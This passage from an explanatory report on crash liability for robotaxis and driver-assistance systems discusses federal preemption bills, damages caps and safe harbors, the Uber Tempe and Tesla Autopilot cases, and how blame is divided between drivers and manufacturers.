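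Smith has two doubts about the wording. The clause refers to complying with a subsection that gives the Department of Transportation power to write regulations, so only the department could comply with it. That looks like a drafting mistake. More seriously, the clause names only some of the bill's provisions, so a company could argue that Congress meant compliance with the others to be a defense.

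The 1966 clause answers part of this second doubt, because it covers every safety standard that NHTSA issues under the act, which is where the bill would place its new standards. But it would not cover the bill's rule on manual controls. That rule would require robotaxis to give passengers a way to order a safe stop and get out, and would then bar NHTSA from requiring a steering wheel or pedals meant only for a human driver. If a train hit a stalled robotaxi because nobody could steer it off the tracks, the company could argue that Congress had decided such cars need no manual controls. Neither savings clause clearly rules out that argument, and after *Geier*, a savings clause would not settle the matter even if it did.

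In January, 13 consumer and safety groups criticized an earlier draft in the National Association of Consumer Advocates' *Disregard for consumer safety, state and local law, and civil justice* (2026). They called the savings clause "extremely ambiguous" and a threat to negligence and product liability suits. They also objected to the draft defining the driving system as the driver, since no court can hold software responsible. The February text has no such definition, and it lists several kinds of state law that the groups feared losing. Their criticism of the safety case, which they compared to a quiz that manufacturers write and grade themselves and never have to hand in, still applies.

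The bill could also hurt victims without changing their right to sue. It would stop states from requiring companies to report crashes to them, and NHTSA would collect the reports in a national database instead. The public could see the data, subject to protections for confidential business information. Lawyers use records of earlier crashes to show that a company knew about a danger, so some design claims would be harder to prove if the database were heavily redacted.

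A House subcommittee approved the SELF DRIVE Act by 12 votes to 11 on February 10, 2026. Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who had co-sponsored it, withdrew her support and voted no, though she expected the parties to agree eventually (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). In May the full Energy and Commerce Committee approved a companion bill on vehicle safety, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act (*E&C Advances 16 Bills to Full House*, 2026), but that bill had no major provisions on automated vehicles, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The SELF DRIVE Act appears not to have moved since February, and its supporters' best chance may be to attach it to the next highway bill.

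### Protecting companies that meet a standard

A safe harbor would protect a company from liability if it met a set standard. Mark Geistfeld's proposal is partly a safe harbor. He would accept a fleet that tests at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles, but would keep the company liable for malfunctions.

Weaker versions already exist. In Texas, if a product met the mandatory federal safety standard for the risk that caused the injury, the court presumes the maker is not liable for its design. The victim can overcome the presumption by showing the standard was inadequate to protect the public. This is sensible when regulators have studied a danger closely, and it leaves victims a remedy when regulators have not.

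For driverless cars, a suitable standard is hard to find. Texas's presumption does little for a robotaxi company, because no federal standard addresses how its software drives. A safe harbor based on the SELF DRIVE Act's safety case would let companies set the standard that protects them. AV STEP, a voluntary federal oversight program that NHTSA proposed in the last days of the Biden administration, could have been a middle way. NHTSA withdrew the proposal in June 2026, after companies indicated that few of them would join and safety groups said a voluntary program was too weak.

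From 1996, Michigan had a strong safe harbor for medicines, which generally barred lawsuits over drugs that the federal Food and Drug Administration had approved. Michigan residents could not bring claims over the painkiller Vioxx, while people in other states settled theirs for billions of dollars. The legislature repealed the safe harbor in 2023.

### Capping pain and suffering or punitive damages

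Caps limit the award but not the victim's right to sue. Many states cap punitive damages, often at a multiple of the compensatory award. Fewer states, including Maryland, Colorado and Ohio, cap damages for pain and suffering in ordinary injury cases. States usually don't cap awards for medical costs and lost pay.

A cap on pain and suffering damages most reduces awards to people who earn little. Suppose a robotaxi hits a retired woman, causing $50,000 in medical costs and $500,000 in pain and suffering. A $150,000 cap would cut her award from $550,000 to $200,000, and a lawyer's one-third fee from about $183,000 to $67,000. A design case against a robotaxi company may need several expert witnesses, so a lawyer who would have taken her case without the cap might turn it down, leaving her with nothing instead of the $200,000 award.

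Caps also lose value to inflation if legislators do not adjust them. In 1975 California limited damages for pain and suffering in medical malpractice cases to $250,000. The limit was the same in 2022, when matching its 1975 purchasing power would have required well over $1 million.

The case for capping punitive damages is stronger, because the victim has already received full compensation. These awards can also be very large. In the Autopilot case *Benavides v. Tesla*, which is on appeal, $200 million of the $243 million verdict was punitive. But a strict cap would defeat the purpose of punitive damages as a deterrent. If only one injured person in four sues successfully, a company pays in compensation for only a quarter of the harm it does, and leaving a danger in place may be cheaper than fixing it. The risk of a large punitive award discourages that choice. A reasonable compromise would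 lift the cap for companies that hide evidence, since concealment stops other victims from suing.

### Ending liability for someone else's driving

Lawmakers can also protect companies from claims over someone else's driving. Congress did this for car rental firms with the Graves Amendment, part of the 2005 highway law. Some states had made a car's owner liable for the driver's negligence, so a rental firm could owe millions because of a careless customer. The amendment ended that liability unless the firm itself was negligent, for instance in maintaining the car. A company that only owns robotaxis and rents them to a separate operator might try to use the same protection.

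In Nevada, Florida and Michigan, a carmaker is also generally not liable for defects that another company introduces when converting the carmaker's vehicle into a driverless one. This is fair, since the carmaker did not choose the software, and the victim can still sue the company that did.

In 2026 Uber backed a much more contested provision, to protect ride-hailing apps from liability for their drivers' crimes and negligence. It was part of the BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion highway bill. The House transportation committee approved the bill by 62 votes to 2, according to the American Society of Civil Engineers' *House Advances BUILD America 250 Surface Transportation Bill*. Bloomberg Law's *Trial Lawyers Vow to Fight Uber-Backed Amendment to Highway Bill* (2026) reports that the American Association for Justice, the trial lawyers' national group, promised to fight the provision.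 The group's chief executive, Linda Lipsen, called it an "unprecedented attempt to give immunity" to companies responsible for sexual assaults, severe injuries and deaths.

For driverless cars, the effect would depend on whether the final wording treats software, or the company behind it, as a driver. If it does, an app that sends a customer another company's robotaxi could avoid claims over the car's driving. If it covers only human drivers, an app company would avoid claims over its human drivers' mistakes, while a robotaxi company would still have to pay for its software's mistakes. That would favor human-driven cars, which people who want to limit liability because driverless cars save lives should dislike.

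The House had not passed the highway bill by August (Roads & Bridges, *Senate Passes Stopgap Transportation Extension, Pushing IIJA Deadline to December*). Congress instead extended the current highway law to December 11, 2026 (Wilson, 2026, *What You Missed in the Transportation Reauthorization This Summer*). In mid-November, a Utah congressman and local business leaders were still calling on Congress to pass the bill, according to an automated local news report (South Valley Ledger, 2026, *The federal highway authority behind south valley road work lapses Dec. 11*).

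State legislatures have had similar fights. Florida, where the *Benavides* crash happened, considered a bill on the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems, but it died in March 2026.

### What followed earlier limits

Supporters of limits often cite the small-airplane industry. American companies shipped about 17,800 of these planes in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Manufacturers blamed lawsuits, many of them over planes that were decades old. Cessna stopped making piston-engine planes in 1986 and promised to start again if Congress limited manufacturers' liability.

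Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act in 1994. It bars most suits against the makers of small planes once a plane is 18 years old, and a new part starts a new 18-year period for that part. Cessna opened a plant in Kansas, as it had promised. By 2000 the industry was shipping about 2,800 planes a year, three times as many as in 1994.

The act probably helped, since Cessna had tied its decision to it, but the late 1990s were also a good time to sell expensive goods. Shipments in 2000 were still only about a sixth of the 1978 total, which suggests that lawsuits were just one cause of the collapse. A recession, the loss of tax breaks for buyers and a large stock of durable used planes had also hurt sales.

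*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), by the economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok, found that a plane's chance of an accident fell by about 13.6% after it reached the 18-year limit and its manufacturer was no longer liable. Owners and pilots seem to have become more careful, for example by flying less at night, because they could no longer expect the manufacturer to pay.

None of this carries over easily to robotaxis. A pilot can decide not to fly in bad weather, but a robotaxi passenger has no control over the driving, and a pedestrian has not chosen to use the car. Congress recognized this difference in 1994 and kept the right to sue for people who were not aboard the plane. It also denied protection to manufacturers that had concealed safety information from regulators. Robotaxi companies also have less of a problem with old products, since they control their fleets and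 can retire cars. The precedent fits privately owned driverless cars better, because some will still be on the road after 18 years.

Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd studied a wider range of limits in *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (2007). They linked state reforms between 1981 and 2000 to about 24,000 fewer accidental deaths, and caps on damages for pain and suffering were among the reforms that seemed to save lives. They suggest that lower liability costs make safety products and medical care cheaper. The study left out motor vehicle deaths, so it offers little evidence about car crashes. States that passed reforms may also have differed from other states in ways the analysis didn't account for.

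The strongest precedent for limits may be the federal vaccine program, which restricted families' right to sue but gave them an easier way to collect compensation. Most of the limits lawmakers are now considering for car companies offer victims nothing in return.

### The case for leaving lawsuits alone

Opponents of limits argue that lawsuits push companies to improve while regulators are still deciding what to require. Smith told senators that state juries tell manufacturers to keep up with new technology when federal standards fall behind. The minivan in *Williamson*, for example, was a 1993 model, and federal rules did not require shoulder belts in every rear inner seat of new cars until 2007. Until then, a manufacturer could follow the federal rules by fitting a lap belt there, and the threat of a lawsuit was one of the few legal reasons to install a shoulder belt instead.

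Smith adds that carmakers dislike lawsuits but "know how to manage" them. They can insure against lawsuits, settle them and include the cost in their prices. He thinks preemption could make matters less predictable, because courts would spend years deciding what a new law means. Courts took decades to work out the 1966 act, which is simpler than the SELF DRIVE Act. This argument is persuasive and should worry companies that want certainty.

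Safety groups doubt that regulators can replace the courts. In Brooks (2026), *Center for Auto Safety testimony for Energy and Commerce*, the center's director says that access to the courts is victims' last protection where regulation is missing. He notes that the industry is still trying to delay rules on automatic emergency braking, a proven technology. He also wants Congress to ban forced arbitration, which can keep passengers out of court even when federal law preserves their claims.

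Companies and their allies also argue that the United States must move quickly to stay ahead of China. Farrah warned the Senate that without a federal framework, American companies are competing "with one hand tied behind their backs." Smith replies that Congress cannot preempt Chinese law, and that companies in China must negotiate with each city before they can run cars there without a safety driver. Local control is unlikely to stop robotaxis in the United States if it has not stopped them in China.

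### Has liability delayed driverless cars or made them safer?

There is little direct evidence that lawsuits have delayed driverless cars. Waymo's recall filings suggest that its fleet grew by almost half in the year to November 2026, without special protection from lawsuits. The biggest setbacks had causes other than lawsuits. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding the business a year later, citing growing competition and the cost of expansion.

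The industry's own requests support the same conclusion. Farrah asked the Senate for a safety case requirement, a national crash database, permission to build cars without manual controls, and more freedom to carry paying passengers during tests, but not for limits on lawsuits. Trade groups may avoid the subject because it is unpopular, and a company that never launched a service because of liability would be hard to identify. Still, if lawsuits were the main obstacle, the industry would probably have mentioned them.

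There is also little evidence that liability has made driverless cars safer. No study seems to have measured the effect, and there have been too few court judgments to measure it well. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), by Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, reviews research on cars, small planes and a childhood vaccine, and finds little sign that lawsuits improved their safety. It argues that regulation and customers' choices already push companies to make widely sold products safer.

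That argument is weakest for people outside the car, because pedestrians cannot choose which company's cars drive past them, while passengers can switch companies after a bad crash. Bad publicity and the fear of losing a permit give companies some reason to protect pedestrians. But federal rules do not cover how the software drives, so lawsuits are one of the few pressures on companies that increase with each injury.

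On this evidence, the delay argument is a good reason to watch liability costs closely, but not yet to limit what injured people can recover. It would be much stronger if insurers stopped covering robotaxis, or if companies with good safety records began leaving cities because of claims.

### The invented crash

Suppose the pedestrian proves that better software was ready before the crash, and the state caps damages for pain and suffering at $150,000. Her damages are $300,000 for medical costs and lost pay and another $300,000 for pain and suffering. Because she was 30% at fault, each amount falls to $210,000. The cap then cuts the pain and suffering award to $150,000, so she collects $360,000 instead of $420,000.

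If the court applied the cap before the 30% reduction, she would collect 70% of $450,000, or $315,000, instead of $360,000. A one-third legal fee would reduce the $360,000 award to $240,000 before expert costs, which is less than her medical bills and lost pay. A cap on punitive damages would not affect her, because nothing suggests that the company behaved outrageously.

She would get nothing if a court found that federal law preempted her claim, or if the company met the terms of a complete safe harbor. Under a Texas-style presumption, she could still win by showing that the standard was inadequate. The SELF DRIVE Act, as written in February, would probably not affect her $420,000 claim. If she had been hit by a robotaxi that Uber's app had sent to a customer, the highway bill might protect Uber, but she could still sue the company whose software was driving.

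## Who is responsible when a human was meant to be watching

Most cars that steer themselves still need a person to watch the road. When one of them kills someone, prosecutors and juries have to divide the blame between that person and the company whose technology was steering. Until 2025, American courts put nearly all of it on the person. That year, a federal jury in Miami ordered Tesla to pay $243 million over a fatal crash involving its Autopilot system. The jury still assigned two-thirds of the fault to the driver, so the verdict shifted less blame to Tesla than the sum suggests.

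### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk, when an Uber test car hit and killed her. Rafaela Vasquez, a safety operator employed by Uber, was at the wheel to take over if the software failed.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, switching back and forth. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

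The software detected the coming collision 1.2 seconds before impact. But Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency response, to stop the car from braking for false alarms, and relied on the operator to step in. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with that braking switched on, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 simulations.

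Vasquez had been looking down for most of the six seconds before the crash. Her phone was streaming a television talent show, though she said in her defense that she was only listening to it. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor supervision of its operators as a contributing factor. The company had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier and rarely checked the footage from its cabin cameras.

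In March 2019 an Arizona county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the next year. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Uber settled civil claims with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. Because Vasquez was its employee, Uber was legally liable for her carelessness, and blaming her would not have saved it any money. Criminal law has no equivalent rule that readily makes employers responsible for their employees' negligence.

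### Drivers in the dock

Kevin Aziz Riad, an ordinary Tesla owner, was using Autopilot in his Model S in December 2019 when the car left a freeway in Gardena, near Los Angeles, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Los Angeles prosecutors charged him with two counts of vehicular manslaughter, apparently the first felony case in the United States against a driver using a widely sold driver-assistance system. He pleaded no contest and received two years' probation in 2023. The prosecutors did not charge Tesla.

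In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. In an automated system, the human operator instead protects the system and its maker, by taking the blame for a failure he or she had little control over.

The criticism is well founded, because people are bad at watching a machine that almost never fails, and they get worse at it as the machine improves. A company that knows this and still makes a bored human its only safeguard has chosen a weak one. In Tempe, Uber, not Vasquez, chose the one-second pause, the single operator and the disabled brakes.

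The usual argument for holding the Tempe safety driver responsible is that she had one task and was paid to do it. Tempe police concluded that the crash was entirely avoidable if she had been watching. Aziz Riad was using a system already on sale to the public, and Tesla instructed him to stay alert. Excusing people who stop watching would also lead more people to do the same.

Both arguments can be right, because one party's blame does not reduce another's. The prosecution of Vasquez is defensible, though it looks wrong that she alone was charged. But proving that a company committed a crime usually requires tying it to the culpable choices of particular people, and in Tempe those choices were spread among many. Civil juries can more easily hold both sides responsible, because they can divide fault by percentage.

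### Tesla's early wins

For some years, juries gave Tesla none of the blame. Justine Hsu's Model S swerved into a curb on a Los Angeles street in 2019 while on Autopilot. She said the airbag broke her jaw, and she sued for more than $3 million. In April 2023 a state jury awarded her nothing. Jurors told Reuters that Tesla had clearly warned that Autopilot did not drive the car by itself. Tesla's manual told owners not to use Autopilot on city streets.

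The first trial over a death came that autumn in Riverside County. Micah Lee's Model 3 had left a highway at about 65 mph, hit a palm tree and burst into flames, killing him and badly injuring his two passengers. The plaintiffs asked for $400 million and said a fault had made the car steer off the road. Tesla answered that Lee had been drinking and that nobody could show Autopilot was on. The jury found no manufacturing defect, by a vote of nine to three.

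Both sets of plaintiffs argued that the car had done something wrong, which is a hard claim to win when there is little evidence of a malfunction and the driver had a duty to correct it. Tesla settled other cases before trial, including one over the death of Walter Huang, who hit a highway barrier in 2018 while a game was running on his phone. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* observes that every fatal Autopilot crash has involved a distracted driver, and that Tesla's strategy has been to say so. The family of Naibel Benavides Leon argued instead that Autopilot had let a driver behave badly when a better design would have stopped him.

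### The crash on Card Sound Road

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S on Autopilot from his office in Boca Raton, Florida, to his home in Key Largo, about 100 miles away. On Card Sound Road, a dark two-lane road with no divider, Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph. McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph, which overrode the speed control but left the automatic steering on.

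The driver was on a call with an airline when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. They had stopped to look at the stars, Michigan Public (2025) reported. She died, and he survived with severe injuries.

McGee admitted to the 911 operator that he had dropped his phone and hadn't been looking. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) records his later testimony. He agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet, about 11 seconds at his speed, and that he knew stopping at signs was his job and not the car's. But he also said he had thought Autopilot would brake for a parked car.

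The victims' side sued McGee and settled with him for an undisclosed sum before suing Tesla, as Tesla points out in its online statement *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety*. Judge Beth Bloom dismissed their claims of manufacturing defect and negligent misrepresentation before trial, which left the jury to decide whether Autopilot's design was defective and whether Tesla had failed to warn about it.

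### What the plaintiffs said was wrong with Autopilot

Their simplest complaint was that the system would switch on where it was not meant to be used. Tesla stated in its manual that the steering function was only for highways and limited-access roads, where there is no cross traffic, yet McGee could still use it on a country road with a stop sign at the end. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the NTSB had urged Tesla and five other carmakers to confine such systems to the conditions they were designed for. One carmaker already did so by 2019 using geofencing, in which the car checks its location against a map of approved roads.

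The plaintiffs also criticized how Tesla checked that drivers were paying attention. The car measured pressure on the steering wheel, which shows that a hand is there but not where the driver is looking. If the driver ignored repeated chimes, Autopilot shut itself off, which is called a strikeout. A driver could cancel the strikeout by putting the car in park and then back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in his first three months of owning the car, some less than ten minutes apart. On the day of the crash, he had already had one and was one chime away from another. Tesla's records showed this pattern, but the company did nothing to restrict him.

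The plaintiffs also argued that the car should have braked or sounded an alarm. Its sensors had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it gave no audible warning. This was the weakest of their design theories, because their own engineering expert, Alan Moore, had not concluded that the emergency brakes should have triggered.

The plaintiffs used Tesla's marketing to explain why a driver might trust the car too much. A 2016 Tesla video told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons." Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said two days before the crash that human intervention would soon make driving less safe. NHTSA later concluded that the name "Autopilot" was misleading. There was little evidence that any of this influenced McGee. He thought he had watched videos of Teslas driving hands-free, but said that Musk's statements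 had not affected his purchase. The plaintiffs' expert on human behavior, Mary Cummings, had no study showing that the name confused drivers.

That weakness mattered less than it might have because the marketing was also evidence of Tesla's state of mind. WSHB, a law firm that defends companies, describes Tesla's public statements as one of the two main issues at trial because they gave the jury a basis for punitive damages.

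### The missing data

Within moments of the crash, the car sent Tesla's servers a "collision snapshot," a file showing what its cameras and software had detected. The copy in the car was then marked for deletion. For years Tesla told the plaintiffs that it did not have the file.

Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* describes how the data came to light. Two months after the crash, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service center, where a technician gave him a thumb drive and said the data was corrupted. In 2024 the plaintiffs' lawyers got the computers back from the police and hired a hacker known online as greentheonly. Working from a copy of the computer's memory, he found the file within minutes, along with proof that Tesla had received it in 2019.

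He turned it into a video for the jury that shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and then a pedestrian at about 116 feet, while planning a path straight through the Tahoe. Hard braking from 62 mph takes roughly 160 feet on a dry road, so by then even perfect software could barely have stopped the car in time, although the car could have hit the Tahoe at a much lower speed.

Tesla's lawyer told jurors that the company had been unable to find the file and had not hidden it, and that the video helped Tesla because it showed how long McGee had to react. Judge Bloom did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but she ordered the company to reimburse the plaintiffs for the cost of recovering it. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told the reporters that the dispute probably had a significant effect on the verdict.

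### How the jury reached $243 million

On August 1, 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the victims' losses at $129 million. Of this, $59 million was for the pain and suffering of Benavides Leon's parents, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. The other $70 million was for Angulo, more than his lawyers had requested.

Florida makes each party pay only its own share of the fault, so Tesla owes 33% of $129 million, or $42.57 million. About $19.5 million of this goes to the Benavides side and $23.1 million to Angulo. McGee's 67% share is more than $86 million, but he had already settled, and he and his insurer probably paid far less.

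The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to about $242.6 million. Comparative fault does not reduce punitive damages, which make up more than four-fifths of that total.

Before trial, Tesla refused the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025). The refusal now looks like an expensive mistake, though it will have saved Tesla about $17 million, before legal fees and interest, if an appeals court strikes out the punitive damages.

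The victims were bystanders, so the verdict helps people outside the car far more than it helps Tesla's customers. If McGee had sued, most states would have awarded him nothing because he bore 67% of the fault. Most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*.

### Tesla's appeal

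In February 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict, Insurance Journal reports. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Business groups filed briefs supporting Tesla in July. The attorneys general of those three states did too, according to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting. The court appears not to have ruled by early December 2026.

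Tesla (2025) argued in its request for a new trial that carmakers are not responsible for all the harm reckless drivers cause. Under Florida law, juries judge a design by the state of the art when it was made. More than 70 models offered driver assistance in 2019, but only the Cadillac CT6 used geofencing and only four cars watched the driver with a camera. Tesla also says geofencing suited the Cadillac because that car allowed hands-free driving on mapped roads, while Autopilot followed lane markings and was meant to be used with hands on the wheel. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) adds in its brief that nobody needs a warning that it is dangerous to run a stop sign while groping for a phone.

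The plaintiffs answer that the Cadillac proves the safer design was possible. This is the better reading of the Florida statute, which refers to scientific and technical knowledge rather than to what most companies sold. Tesla's manual said the system was not meant for such a road, so it is hard to argue that blocking it there would have made the car less useful in any way Tesla had promised. Tesla has a stronger defense on emergency braking. Carmakers at the time designed these systems to react to the back of a vehicle in the same lane, and a car that brakes for objects beside the road will also brake for things that aren't there and get hit from behind.

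Tesla's case on causation is strong. McGee had his foot on the accelerator and, by Tesla's account, his hands on the wheel for the last 20 seconds. He drove the road regularly and had always braked for that stop sign himself. Drivers without Autopilot drop phones and run the same sign, and both plaintiffs' experts admitted that McGee might have crashed anyway. Tesla concludes that he was the sole cause.

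Cummings answered that McGee reached for the phone because he felt the car would compensate for his inattention. She also thought the stricter rules Tesla introduced in a 2023 recall would probably have suspended him from using Autopilot that day. Nobody can prove what he would have done in a car that needed constant steering, but people are probably less willing to search the floor at 62 mph when the car isn't keeping itself in the lane. Tesla can be legally liable without being the only cause of the crash, or even the main one. The jury's decision to assign Tesla 33% of the fault looks like a fair compromise on such uncertain evidence.

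Florida allows punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, a level of fault that its courts compare to manslaughter. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a Florida appeals court refused to allow them over another fatal Autopilot crash, partly because the system was state of the art and Tesla had warned drivers. Tesla's supporters say that decision settles the matter. Judge Bloom distinguished the case because the court was ruling before trial on whether the plaintiff could add a punitive claim. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law group, replies that the ruling came after discovery had finished.

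Tesla's best argument is that the punitive award is too large. Florida generally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. If the baseline is Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, the cap is $127.7 million. The plaintiffs want to use the full $129 million, which would raise the cap to $387 million and allow the full award, and the Chamber says Judge Bloom used the same figure. But in a 2023 tobacco case, *Coates v. R.J. Reynolds*, the Florida Supreme Court used the reduced compensatory award to judge whether punitive damages were excessive. The Chamber says that under the plaintiffs' reading, a company 1% to blame for a $1 million loss would owe $10,000 in compensation and up to $3 million in punitive damages. The cap has an exception for companies that knowingly endanger people for unreasonable financial gain, but the foundation says the plaintiffs gave it up at a hearing.

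Tesla also argues that the US Constitution limits the punitive award to the size of the compensatory one. The Supreme Court has suggested this limit for cases where compensation is substantial, but has not made it a fixed rule.

| If the appeals court… | Compensatory | Punitive | Tesla pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| upholds the whole verdict | $42.6m | $200m | $242.6m |
| applies the cap to Tesla's share | $42.6m | $127.7m | $170.3m |
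| limits punishment to a 1:1 ratio | $42.6m | $42.6m | $85.1m |
| removes punitive damages | $42.6m | $0 | $42.6m |
| finds Tesla not liable | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The court could also order a new trial. Tesla says the jury should not have heard about the missing data, Musk's predictions or other Autopilot crashes.

The Chamber also objects to the incentives the verdict creates. It calls the verdict an "innovation tax" and says Tesla could have reduced its risk by selling a car with no driver assistance at all. This concern would be more serious if the features at issue clearly saved lives. Automatic emergency braking does, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund, reported in 2024 that it had found little evidence that systems like Autopilot prevent crashes. The plaintiffs wanted Tesla to limit Autopilot to the places where Tesla said it should be used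 and to drivers who were watching, not to remove it.

### Settlements and new suits since the verdict

Brett Schreiber, the lawyer who won the Miami case, said he would ask the jury in his next case, over the death of a 15-year-old boy in California, for more than a billion dollars. Tesla settled that case in September 2025, before trial.

Tesla has continued to settle lawsuits in 2026. In June it resolved a suit over a pedestrian killed by a car using Full Self-Driving, its more advanced system, which also requires human supervision. By early September it had settled with the family of Genesis Mendoza Martinez, who died in 2023 when his Model S hit a fire truck parked across a California freeway. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), describes both settlements and says the judge in the Mendoza case had let the family pursue a fraud claim based on Tesla's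 statements about Autopilot. The terms are confidential. Because Mendoza was the driver, the settlement may mean that marketing claims give drivers' families some leverage even where comparative fault works against them.

The driver's conduct is still central in new cases. In June 2026 the family of a 76-year-old woman sued Tesla and the driver of a Model 3 that had crashed into her home in Katy, Texas, killing her. The driver said the car was on Autopilot (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). The NTSB has since found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode the system (Law360, *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*). This family has a harder case to make than the plaintiffs in the McGee crash, because McGee pressed the pedal only part of the way and left Autopilot's steering on.

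### When the car hands control back

Blame is harder to assign at Level 3, where the driver is allowed to stop watching until the car alerts him to take over. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, the first Level 3 system on sale in the United States, gave drivers ten seconds to respond and stopped the car if they didn't. A driver who sleeps through a timely alert is careless in much the way McGee was. Blaming a driver who got no alert, or got one a second before the collision, would repeat what Elish criticizes.

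Britain and Germany have specific laws on when the human is responsible, while most US states leave it to general negligence law. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driver's seat of an authorized self-driving car will be immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, and will become responsible again only after the car asks them to take over and a set transition period ends. Since 2017, German law has let drivers turn their attention away from the road, but they must stay alert enough to take over when the system asks or when obvious circumstances require it. The British rule protects the human better because the German one leaves room to argue afterward about what was obvious.

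### The invented crash with a driver at the wheel

Suppose the car that hit the pedestrian had been privately owned and using driver assistance. The owner would owe her nothing, even if he was reading a text message, because an attentive driver would have hit her too. She could still sue the manufacturer over its software, but because the company sold this car, she might have to show that the better software was feasible when the car left the factory.

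If she had instead stepped out early enough for a watching driver to stop, but this driver was not watching, a jury might assign 30% of the fault to her, 45% to the driver and 25% to the manufacturer for a weak attention check. On her $600,000 of losses, the driver would owe $270,000 and the manufacturer $150,000. In Florida, neither has to cover the other's share, so if the driver had a $50,000 policy limit and no savings, she would collect $200,000 in total. A robotaxi company that owed both shares would have paid her $420,000.

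She would do better in California, where the manufacturer must also cover any of her medical costs and lost earnings that the driver cannot pay, so it could owe up to $285,000. In either state, her claim is worth less because a human was at the wheel, unless he is rich or well insured.

### What carries over to cars with nobody watching

The Benavides plaintiffs' point about roads applies directly to robotaxis. If a company sets limits on where its cars can drive safely and then lets them drive elsewhere, plaintiffs can use those limits as evidence against it. They can also use records showing that a company recorded a warning sign 23 times and did nothing. Robotaxi companies record far more than Tesla did in 2019, so their lawyers will find it even harder to argue that the company did not know. The marketing evidence also applies, though injured pedestrians would mainly use it to seek punitive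 damages, since they do not rely on advertisements.

In a robotaxi crash, plaintiffs can't claim that the car failed to monitor its driver, and the company can't argue that the driver should have looked up. If the car on Card Sound Road had been a robotaxi and the jury had found its company liable, the company would have owed the full $129 million in compensation, because there would have been no driver to be assigned 67% of the fault, as McGee was. Under Florida's cap, punitive damages could then have reached $387 million. However, the jury punished Tesla largely for encouraging people to trust a system that needed watching, and a robotaxi company doesn't ask anyone to watch the car.

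Remote staff can be distracted too, but the company pays for their mistakes, as Uber did for Vasquez's.

Criminal law changes most when nobody is at the wheel, because there is usually no individual whose lapse resembles an ordinary driving offense. After a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, federal prosecutors brought a case against the company only for filing a false report that left out the dragging. Cruise admitted this in 2024 and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

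## How lawsuits change when the only defendant is a large company

A crash victim who sues a driver rarely collects more than the driver's insurance pays. A robotaxi company has much more money, so lawyers have a reason to investigate crashes they would once have ignored. The money also attracts weak claims and some dishonest ones, and it lets the company fight a lawsuit for longer than a driver could.

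### Ambulance chasing and lawful advertising

Ambulance chasing means soliciting accident victims as clients, usually soon after the crash. The US Supreme Court considered an example in *Ohralik v. Ohio State Bar Association* (1978). Albert Ohralik, an Ohio lawyer, heard about a car crash, visited the 18-year-old driver while she was in traction in the hospital, and later signed her up as a client there. He also went uninvited to her passenger's home with a hidden tape recorder. The court upheld his suspension because an in-person sales pitch pressures an injured person to answer on the spot.

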